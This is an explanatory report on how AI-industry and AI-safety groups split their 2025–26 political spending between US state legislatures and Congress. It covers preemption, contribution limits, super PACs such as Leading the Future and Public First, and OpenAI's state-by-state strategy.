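# State and federal targets for AI safety political spending in the United States

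## What can political money buy in a state capital and in Washington?

Political spending on AI safety is money that donors, companies and advocacy groups put into elections, lobbying and public campaigns to win stricter rules for advanced artificial intelligence. This money can target state legislatures, such as those in Sacramento and Albany, or Congress and the federal agencies. Opponents of stricter rules face the same choice. So far the states have done most of the lawmaking. By March 2026 the federal government had produced no significant statute or regulation on AI, whereas all 50 states had considered AI bills in 2025 and 38 had adopted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026).

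### What each level can require

A state can impose duties on anyone who sells or runs an AI system within its borders. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a typical proposal from Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, that would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. New York enacted an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. States also keep their older powers over fraud, consumer protection, land use and their own purchasing. The White House wants Washington to take the larger role, but its March 2026 proposal would leave states much of this authority. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists generally applicable laws, the siting of infrastructure and state governments' own uses of AI among the powers preserved.

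States have no power over export controls. The Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers may have the advanced chips used to train AI models, and it keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign firms to which it restricts American exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the department issued a rule that month aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries, and a week later added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list. By May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

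National security testing is federal too, since judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon often takes classified knowledge. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develops methods for testing and evaluating models. CAISI is not written into statute, so an administration can reshape it as it likes. MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told an industry meeting he wanted to put it into statute.

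Only Congress can set one rule for the whole country. On the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued that differing state definitions and duties raise costs, most of all for small firms, and may drive some services out of a state. Fiefia answered that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the association representing governors of both parties is asking for federal oversight of national and international risks, with room for states to govern uses of AI in areas they already oversee.

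That division is awkward for donors who worry most about catastrophe, because it leaves that risk to Congress, which has yet to legislate. Fiefia would give Washington the catastrophic risks that cross state lines, yet he sponsors a state bill on safety protocols. Those positions are consistent if the state bill is a stopgap, and he does say that states stepped in because Congress had not acted.

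### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. In the AI debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, it means that Congress would override state laws with national standards. Congress can write a preemption clause into a statute, but courts sometimes find preemption without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two routes: federal regulation may be so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states, or a state law may conflict with the federal one, because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The most important question for a strict state law is whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. Floor preemption displaces only weaker state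 laws and lets stricter ones stand. The Clean Water Act works this way, according to ChangeLab Solutions, and states have adopted tougher water quality standards under it. Ceiling preemption bars states from going beyond the federal rule, so a stricter state law falls even when a company could easily comply with both. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the companies that train the most capable models, was under revision in November 2026 over whether it should set a floor or a ceiling.

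### Four channels for money

Hard money is a gift made directly to a candidate's campaign, which then decides how to spend it. Federal law caps these gifts tightly. For the 2025–26 cycle, an individual may give a candidate for Congress $3,500 per election, up from $3,300, for a total of $7,000 across the primary and the general election (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). Each state sets its own limits for its own legislators. The table draws on *State Limits on Contributions to Candidates* (2025) from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), and the New York figures match those in Hamilton County's *2026 Contribution Limits*.

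| Candidate for | Individual, per election | Primary and general together | Gifts from a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House or Senate | $3,500 | $7,000 | Banned |
| California Senate or Assembly | $5,900 | $11,800 | $5,900 per election |
| New York Senate | $5,000 | $10,000 | Allowed, within $5,000 a year for all state candidates and committees |
| New York Assembly | $3,000 | $6,000 | Allowed, within the same yearly total |
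| Illinois legislature | $7,300 | $14,600 | $14,600 per election |
| Texas legislature | No limit | No limit | Banned |

Except in the New York Assembly, a donor may give more to a state legislator than to a member of Congress. If a hundred donors each give the maximum in both the primary and the general election, a congressional candidate receives $700,000 and a California legislator receives $1.18 million, even though the California campaign normally costs less.

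State contribution caps can also be avoided or lifted. In California a donor may give a party $49,000 a year for state candidates, and the party may pass any amount to a legislator, according to *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*, a chart from the FPPC, the state's campaign finance regulator. NPR Illinois' *Donation Limits Lifted In Some Illinois House Contests* (2018) explained that the Illinois elections board can lift the caps in the middle of a legislative race once a super PAC spends more than $100,000 on it, or once a candidate puts $100,000 of personal money into the campaign. An outside group that spends heavily in Illinois may therefore allow supporters of the candidate it opposes to give unlimited amounts.

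A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that the group does not coordinate with any campaign. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits* confirms that such committees may take unlimited money from companies and unions as well as from individuals. California likewise sets no cap on contributions to a committee that does not itself give to state candidates. This is the channel for a donor with millions to spend, and both sides of the AI debate use it at the state and federal levels. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, had catalogued more than 175 of the resulting advertisements by August 2026, and that researchers found most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. An advertisement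 about something else can do little to persuade voters about AI policy, so the spending presumably works by changing who wins and what sitting politicians expect to happen to them if they oppose the group that is spending.

A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt advocacy organisation. It may lobby without limit, keep its donors private, and do some election work as long as elections are not its main business. An ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), may lobby only within limits and must stay out of campaigns entirely. Unlike gifts to a charity, gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible. Public First Action, the largest of the groups that favour stricter AI rules, is a 501(c)(4).

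Lobbying means paying people to make a case to lawmakers and officials who already hold office. No law caps the amount. The work is often routine, such as testifying at a hearing, suggesting wording for an amendment, or writing to a governor. It can also fail completely. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it.

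In California, political money can also go toward ballot measures, which let voters make law and have no federal equivalent. The FPPC places no limit on contributions to committees that campaign for or against a measure.

### Legislatures directly, agencies at one remove

Voters elect every legislator who votes on a bill, so money that changes an election can change a vote. Money affects chip export licences less directly, because the officials who grant them are unelected. The president appoints the senior officials, the Senate confirms them, and Congress writes the statutes and budgets they work under. A donor who cares about export controls can help elect a president, or members of Congress who may then press the department that grants the licences, but the donor's influence can weaken along either route.

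The second route was visible in the weeks after the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and incoming committee leaders promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the administration's chip sales. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties tried to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Hearings and subpoenas can embarrass a department and slow it down, but only a statute can require it to refuse a licence.

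Lobbyists can appeal directly to officials, including the president, without trying to influence an election. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with the president. The timing does not prove that the lobbying caused the decision, but few safety groups could hope for similar access to the president.

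In the states, election money can influence who enforces an AI law as well as who writes it. Many states elect their attorney general, the official who usually takes companies to court under state law. Democrats newly won that office in five states in November 2026, including Texas and Ohio. The Commerce Department's leaders are appointed, so election money cannot influence their selection directly.

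### From bill to law

In a state legislature, a bill usually goes first to a committee, whose chair can let it die without a vote. The chamber's leaders then decide whether it reaches the floor, where it ordinarily needs a simple majority. All four states in the table have two chambers, so the bill goes through the same process in the second chamber before the governor signs or vetoes it. Most of the power to stop a bill is held by a few people: the committee chairs, the chamber leaders and the governor.

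State bills can move quickly. Connecticut's SB 5 went from that committee hearing to a plea for a veto in about nine weeks. But bills can also fail, even with a powerful sponsor. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, failed in 2026 to get his own "AI bill of rights" through the legislature, Jenkins notes, while Fiefia withdrew his Utah bill the same year and plans to bring it back in the next session. When a state bill fails, its supporters often have to wait a year to try again.

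Congress has committees and leaders like those in a state legislature, but passing a bill there is much harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and come to a vote. Certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority, though the rules restrict what they may contain. While preparing his own AI legislation, Obernolte said that any substantive bill has to be bipartisan because "we need 60 votes in the Senate", MeriTalk reported. After the election, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress, by the count of Lau and colleagues, so they will still be four senators short of 60 even if they all agree. The president can also veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. For that, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House.

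These hurdles make federal bills expensive to pass and cheaper to block. Forty-one senators can block most bills, whether they would impose safety duties or override state laws that already do. A safety donor who mainly wants to protect existing state laws therefore needs far less from Washington than one who wants a new national law.

### Cost per unit of influence

To compare spending at the two levels, one needs a measure that covers more than the price of a campaign. Influence per dollar is the product of three factors:

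influence per dollar = (change in the chance of an outcome per dollar) × (value of the outcome) × (chance that the outcome survives)

The cost per unit of influence is the inverse of this product, so lower is better. The outcome might be a new law, a defeated bill or an agency rule. Its value is how much it would reduce risk while in force. Survival means that no later statute, court or administration undoes it before it has had its intended effect.

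An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. Let one unit be the value of a strong state law that remains in force. Suppose $1 million raises the chance of passing such a law by five percentage points, and the law has a 60 per cent chance of surviving. The money buys 0.05 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.03 units, at about $33 million per unit. Suppose the same $1 million raises the chance of a federal law by only half a percentage point, but that law is worth ten times as much and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The money then buys 0.045 units, at about $22 million per unit. Federal spending is the better value in this case, even though it raises the chance of passage by only a tenth as much. If the federal law is worth only five times as much as the state law, its cost per unit doubles to about $44 million, and state spending is the better value.

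Election spending affects a policy outcome only if the money changes who wins the seat, the winner votes differently than the loser would have, and that vote affects the result. Lobbying requires fewer steps, but it has to persuade whoever is in office. A policy win may not last in Washington, as in the states, because one administration can reverse another's agency decisions.

The value of a state law is the hardest factor to estimate, since part of it may depend on what Congress does next. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the panel that Keith covered that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. If Congress did so, a state law would still have justified some of the money spent on it, even if a federal law later replaced it. A state law can also provoke the industry into seeking a federal limit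 on what states can require, which reduces the law's value.

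## How has the AI industry divided its money between the states and Congress?

The AI industry's biggest political donors targeted different levels of government in the 2025–26 cycle. Meta gave $65 million to committees that back candidates for state office. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded mainly by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, targeted Congress. OpenAI itself lobbied a few large states for matching laws. Anthropic is also part of the industry, but it funds groups that want stricter rules, so its money is counted with theirs.

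The AI industry directed its money at the presidency before either the states or Congress. Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, traces the industry's heavy spending to late 2024 in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The money went first to the incoming Trump administration and later, as the midterms approached, to Congress.

### Meta's four committees

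Meta launched two committees in autumn 2025. The American Technology Excellence Project, which can operate in many states and backs both parties, received $45 million that September. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California received $20 million to support candidates of either party for state office there. Freeman (2026), in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, cites Politico for these figures, which Politico took from tax forms and state filings.

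Two more committees appeared in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, the Forge the Future Project backs Republicans and started in Texas, where Meta is building three data centres. Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats and started in Illinois, in at least four state legislative races. Republicans control the Texas legislature and Democrats control Illinois's, so Meta could support the party in power in each state.

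The newer committees do not seem to have added to the total. The two gifts of 2025 already total $65 million, and the American Technology Excellence Project pays for Meta's spending outside California, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta's record-breaking $65 million political spend targets lawmakers*. Adding the Texas and Illinois spending to the $45 million would therefore probably count it twice.

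AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that Meta explained its state spending by complaining of a flood of overly burdensome AI bills, which it worried would create a patchwork of different rules. Brian Baker, the Republican strategist who runs the American Technology Excellence Project alongside a Democratic consulting firm, said the country needed state legislators "who will champion our tech future", according to Quartz. Congress had failed to stop the states from legislating, which gave a company with this worry an obvious reason to try to influence state politics directly.

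Not all of that $65 million went to opposing the kind of law that safety donors care about. Meta's committees were most active in states considering AI legislation or a moratorium on data centres, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. A legislator who favours data centres might still vote to require frontier developers to publish their safety protocols.

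Meta's corporate PAC, a committee that makes capped donations to candidates, gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. That is about one per cent of the $65 million. The caps exaggerate the difference, and Meta also lobbies in Washington, but it could legally have given unlimited sums to a federal super PAC. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also use corporate PACs for federal donations, although Alphabet's Google has joined Meta in funding a super PAC for California legislative races.

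### What Meta took back

Freeman notes that the American Technology Excellence Project had spent little more than $329,000 by the end of 2025, largely on polling, consultants and lawyers, while the California committee began 2026 with $19.7 million of its $20 million. The Daily Beast, citing the New York Times, reported that the American Technology Excellence Project refunded Meta $22 million in two payments in July and August 2026, and that the California committee refunded it $3 million in August.

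After refunds, Meta gave $23 million to the multistate committee and $17 million to the California committee. The $40 million total includes money the committees had already spent. The multistate committee returned almost half of its money and the California committee only 15 per cent, which suggests that Meta was more committed to its plans in California than elsewhere.

Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them, and the public record does not establish the reason. The committees may have had more money than they could use, since the Texas and Illinois primaries were already over and state races are cheap. Meta may instead have decided that AI money was becoming a liability for the candidates who received it.

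### Leading the Future's bet on Congress

Leading the Future wants Congress to enact one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Jenkins that combining protection with innovation would be very difficult "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion". Meta has to win in each state and defend each result, while a federal law could decide the issue for every state at once. If Leading the Future succeeded, much of Meta's state spending would become unnecessary.

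The network launched in August 2025 with a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big. The amount it raised depends on whether pledges are counted. A syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit after the election put the amount committed at $140 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives $125 million from donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, described their gift as roughly a third of the network's funding, which would make the total about $75 million.

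The network's accounts at the end of the cycle suggest a similar total, about $75 million. NDTV Profit reports that the network spent at least $54 million, and Stan reports that it had just over $20 million left in the bank. The difference between this total and $125 million or $140 million may be pledges that donors never paid, or spending that the $54 million omits.

Brockman backed out of a pledge to give Leading the Future a second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the network's campaign against Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing the New York Times, dates the withdrawal to September 2026. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. According to Encode, Brad Carson, who co-founded the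 rival network Public First, credits his side's super PACs with pushing OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He has an interest in that explanation, and the employees' objections alone could have been enough.

### Why 41 winners out of 48 prove little

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85 per cent) had won by NDTV Profit's count, with two races still undecided. But many of the seats were safe seats, which one party almost always wins. If each of the 48 had begun with an 85 per cent chance of winning, about 41 would have won without any help.

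White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which super PACs give fairly small sums to near-certain winners. This can buy or reward loyalty, and it makes the super PACs' record look good. Crypto groups had done the same before. White found that 82 per cent of the candidates one crypto advocacy group endorsed in 2024 already had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning.

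AI groups mostly avoided contested races in November, which are a harder test of their spending. By late October, these races had accounted for only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending, according to an analysis of federal filings by Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The three best-known candidates Leading the Future backed in such races all lost: Darline Graham, who ran for the Senate in South Carolina, and the House candidates Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Stan puts the spending on Graham by two linked super PACs at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit puts the network's share at just over $4.1 million. These defeats are weak evidence that the money failed, because all three candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won widely. Graham may also have seemed a safe choice at first. In September, the network had announced $2 million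 for Republican Senate candidates in South Carolina, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Dakota, all states that Republicans usually carry.

The money had its best chance of changing who went to Congress in the primaries. In a safe district the dominant party's primary usually decides who gets the seat, so a candidate certain to win in November may have had a close race in the spring. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, about $8 million of it against Bores, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The network thought money went further in primaries, both in making candidates known and in shaping their views on AI. According to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, 25 of the first 28 candidates the network backed won their primaries, with two contests still to come. But some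 of these candidates were favourites in their primaries too. When the network pledged $1.5 million to three Republican primary candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, President Trump had already endorsed two of them, Fox News reported.

Helping a friendly candidate win does not guarantee their vote. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, told reporters after the election that he wanted federal guardrails on AI. That risk matters less to a group that mainly wants to stop or weaken bills, because access to lawmakers can be enough, according to NDTV Profit.

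### The network's smaller effort in the states

In April 2026 Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republicans for state legislatures in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah, and promised to follow with a list of Democrats. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026) lists two sitting House speakers among them, Daniel Perez of Florida and Matt Hall of Michigan. Because speakers have power over which bills reach the floor, endorsing one may matter as much as endorsing many other legislators.

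The endorsements are in tension with the network's claim that AI policy should be made in Washington. When the network announced them, Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, said that states play "a critical role in getting this right". Unless Congress overrides state laws, a group that dislikes those laws has good reason to want allies in the legislatures that write them.

It also entered two races for governor. In Kansas it spent $800,000 to support Ty Masterson, the president of the state Senate, who won the Republican primary in August, Jenkins reports. In Florida it pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, and spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. Donalds won, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for him, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption.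 Florida is probably the cycle's clearest case of the industry helping a candidate win and getting the opposite of the policy it wanted.

### OpenAI's plan for matching state laws

OpenAI says that it does not direct Leading the Future, although the Revolving Door Project points to reporting that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policy. Lehane described a different plan, which he calls "reverse federalism", in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a Politico interview published on 20 May (Bordelon, 2026). Under this plan, several large states would pass closely matching laws, so that developers would in effect face a single national standard without federal legislation.

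California and New York passed similar laws requiring developers of advanced AI to disclose and report on their safety practices, after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists. OpenAI then endorsed a similar bill in Illinois, which Lehane expected to reach Governor JB Pritzker when the session ended on 31 May. If it became law, three powerful Democratic states would have laws for other Democratic states to copy. Lehane took this state-by-state approach from data privacy, where the industry won near-identical laws in many states while Congress never passed one. Privacy advocates widely regard those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they kept people from suing over violations.

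Lehane defends the plan by arguing that these states were going to regulate AI anyway, and only the form of regulation was undecided. He would still prefer a federal law. He found governors especially useful, saying that Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York worried that an overly strict law would hurt their states' AI economies. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions.

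Nathan Calvin, who works on state policy at the safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently tried to weaken California's law and had succeeded in weakening New York's. He was surprised that the Illinois bill OpenAI endorsed adds mandatory audits by outside firms, because he had expected the company to ask for the weaker New York and California terms. A plan for states to copy one another's laws can therefore spread stricter rules as well as looser ones, depending on which state the others copy. It may also weaken the industry's main argument for a federal override, since matching laws in large states make the rules less of a patchwork.

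Republican states are the obvious gap, and Lehane suggested that laws there might put more weight on children's safety. By September OpenAI was hiring for work in those states. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new staff included a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House and would handle state policy across the Southeast.

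### Adding up the money

By August, according to Jenkins, AI-focused PACs had spent $55.5 million on federal races, and more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state races. State races therefore received a little over a quarter of the total. Their share of the industry's own spending was larger, because the federal figure includes spending by groups that want stricter rules, while the state money came mostly from Meta and Google.

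Leading the Future's filings are also hard to follow. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Announced sums are even less reliable than filings. Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group friendly to the Trump administration, claimed in March to have $100 million, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no spending almost three months later. The table omits that $100 million.

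| Level | Money | Date | Source | Overlap or difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Meta to the American Technology Excellence Project: $45 million | September 2025 | Freeman | Appears to cover the Texas and Illinois committees |
| States | Meta to its California committee: $20 million | 2025 | Freeman | Separate from the $45 million |
| States | Refunds to Meta: $25 million | July–August 2026 | The Daily Beast | Cuts Meta's $65 million to $40 million |
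| States | All AI money in state races: over $20 million | August 2026 | Jenkins | Overlaps with Meta's gifts, which paid for much of it |
| States | Leading the Future, governors: over $2 million in Florida, $800,000 in Kansas | August–November 2026 | NDTV Profit; Jenkins | The Florida pledge was $5 million |
| Mainly Congress | Leading the Future, committed: $140 million | Cycle to November 2026 | NDTV Profit | Scripps News gives $125 million; spending plus cash left is about $75 million |
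| Mainly Congress | Leading the Future, spent: at least $54 million | November 2026 | NDTV Profit | May include the races for governor |
| Congress | Leading the Future, by stage: $27.38 million on primaries, about $10 million on the general election | November 2026 | UA.News; Stan | About $17 million below the $54 million; running costs and state races may explain some of it |
| Congress | All AI super PACs, 68 seats: $79 million | November 2026 | Stan | Includes Public First, which wants stricter rules |
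| Not divided by level | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors: over $180 million | September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center | Includes Anthropic; overlaps with the spending above |

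## How have AI safety advocates divided theirs?

AI safety advocates put almost all of their known election money into races for Congress, although the main American laws on AI safety came from state legislatures. Public First, the largest of their groups, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, NDTV Profit reports. By mid-August it had spent a little over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, the state race where its spending is best documented.

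### Who pays for Public First

Public First consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart lead the group, which they announced in November 2025 with an initial goal of raising $50 million. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Bores lost his primary for Congress in that period, and the organisers said donors were reacting to the industry's spending against candidates who favour regulation.

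Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February, and a source told Axios at the end of June that it had given nothing since. Its share of the $80 million was therefore a quarter at most, not the half that Scripps News reported. Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July. If that gift brought Public First's total to about $100 million, Anthropic had provided about 40 per cent, or less if other donors also gave in July.

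Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any federal, state or local race. The restriction may have little practical effect, because if Anthropic pays for policy staff and educational advertising, Public First can save other donors' money for campaigns. Those donors had given about $60 million by the end of June.

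Most of these donors are anonymous, though Carson said they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Super PACs must name their donors, but they often name only the nonprofit. Jobs and Democracy PAC, for example, had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, about three-quarters of it from Public First Action, according to filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Some donors gave to the super PACs directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First PAC more than $2 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

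### The objection to Anthropic's money

Critics distrust a campaign for AI regulation that depends heavily on an AI company. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the technology writer Molly White said the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The companies compete for customers, staff and funding, and both were planning to sell shares to the public in 2026, according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", a small group of companies, executives and investors with an obvious interest in how the government regulates them. The association can also hurt candidates. Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires because Public First supported him.

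When it announced its first gift, Anthropic (2026) replied that effective rules would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It also said transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare smaller competitors. By July it was asking for independent evaluations, civil penalties and government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company that wanted only light regulation would have no reason to ask for a power that could stop its own products.

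The reply is less convincing on competition. A rule that applies equally to every large developer still costs less for a company that already complies. Because many of Public First's donors are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how much of its election money came from people who own part of Anthropic.

### Seventeen candidates for Congress

Public First did less than it had planned. In February it intended to back 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*). In July Carson spoke of 50 to 60 races. The group eventually backed 17 candidates for Congress, ten of whom won.

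That is a win rate of 59 per cent, against 85 per cent for Leading the Future, but the two rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future chose so many safe seats. By early July, every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had won, so most of its later defeats probably came in November. By then it was giving its candidates little help. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Jobs and Democracy PAC had only $670,390 left at the end of September.

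Public First concentrated its money much more than its rival did. By the middle of 2026 it had spent $23.3 million across 14 races, according to White's publication, Citation Needed, and $13.2 million of that supported Bores, a Manhattan Democrat and the group's best-known candidate. The rest went mostly to Republican races, with about $2.4 million for Democrats and $6.5 million for Republicans, including Carlos De La Cruz in Texas ($1.5 million) and Celeste Maloy in Utah (about $1 million).

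Later spending must account for some of the gap between that $23.3 million and the $63 million the group claims. Some is probably advertising that praises a politician without asking anyone to vote, which the nonprofit can run itself. In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project for Republicans who had supported AI safeguards, and the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* lists Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among the first four. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so advertisements about him could reward his position on AI but not win a seat.

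### Two races for governor

Donalds was also among those first four Republicans. Public First Action began advertising for him in mid-July and had spent more than $2 million by mid-August, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). Stewart said Donalds had been "unequivocal that states should have a role to play", especially while the federal government was slow to act.

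Donalds's position was less clear. In private conversations and questionnaires he had endorsed a light federal standard. He also had Trump's endorsement and was far ahead in the polls, so neither network's money was likely to decide the race. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a group that studies money in politics, said the rivals disagreed about policy but "they agree money gets you in the room".

Public First got the position it wanted from Donalds, though probably not because of its advertisements. Heddles (2026) reported on 1 June, six weeks before the advertisements began, that Donalds had sided with DeSantis against a federal override and promised to revisit the governor's AI bill of rights. The advertisements may still have made it harder for him to change his mind.

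In February, the group also began advertising for Senator Marsha Blackburn in Tennessee's race for governor. The Florida money alone was a little over 3 per cent of the $63 million. Tennessee and any later spending in Florida would raise that share, but spending on state races would have had to exceed $6 million to reach a tenth of the total. Both candidates were running for governor, so neither race put a friendly legislator in office to write or sponsor a bill.

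### Guardrails Alliance and employees' own gifts

Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Jenkins reports that its supporters include union members, AI safety researchers and progressives. It has also taken money from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Its opponents' biggest donors come from the same two firms. Guardrails Alliance spent $285,000 supporting Bores. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, created another super PAC that supported Bores.

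Employees of AI companies also gave hard money. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations totalling more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. They gave an average of $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees gave a little over $300,000, and many of their largest donors appeared to work on safety. Anthropic employees gave $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's AI safety law. Together, the two received about a third of the Anthropic total.

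Transformer argues that this money may do more good than its size suggests. A campaign can spend a direct gift on staff, rallies or its own message, whereas a super PAC has to guess what would help and can do damage if it guesses wrong. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for SecureAI, said candidates want their campaigns fully funded with hard money before a super PAC adds anything. The argument is plausible, but Public First's advertising for Bores cost about 70 times what Anthropic employees had given him by March, so their gifts would have to be far more effective per dollar to matter as much.

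Transformer took its totals from federal filings, which do not cover gifts to candidates for state office. Some employees may also have given to state legislators, so the totals cannot show how employees divided their money between federal and state candidates. Anthropic's corporate PAC, which the company announced in April, had raised another $119,019 from employees but had not yet chosen any candidates to support.

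| Money on the safety side | Amount | Period | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, all midterm spending | Over $63 million | To November 2026 | Mostly Congress | NDTV Profit, from the group's own figures |
| Public First, 14 races | $23.3 million, included above | To mid-2026 | Congress | Citation Needed |
| Public First, Florida governor | Over $2 million, probably included above | To mid-August 2026 | State | Insurance Journal |
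| Guardrails Alliance, for Bores | $285,000 | June 2026 | Congress | Jenkins |
| Anthropic employees, hard money | Over $880,000 | To March 2026 | Federal filings only | Transformer |
| OpenAI employees, hard money | Over $300,000 | To March 2026 | Federal filings only | Transformer |

### The state work that election records miss

Advocates win state laws mainly by lobbying. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation are among the groups that fund it. The table's totals exclude lobbying because campaign filings do not cover it. States keep their own lobbying registers. A nonprofit's federal tax return does not break down its lobbying by state, and the 2026 returns for groups that use the calendar year are not due until May 2027.

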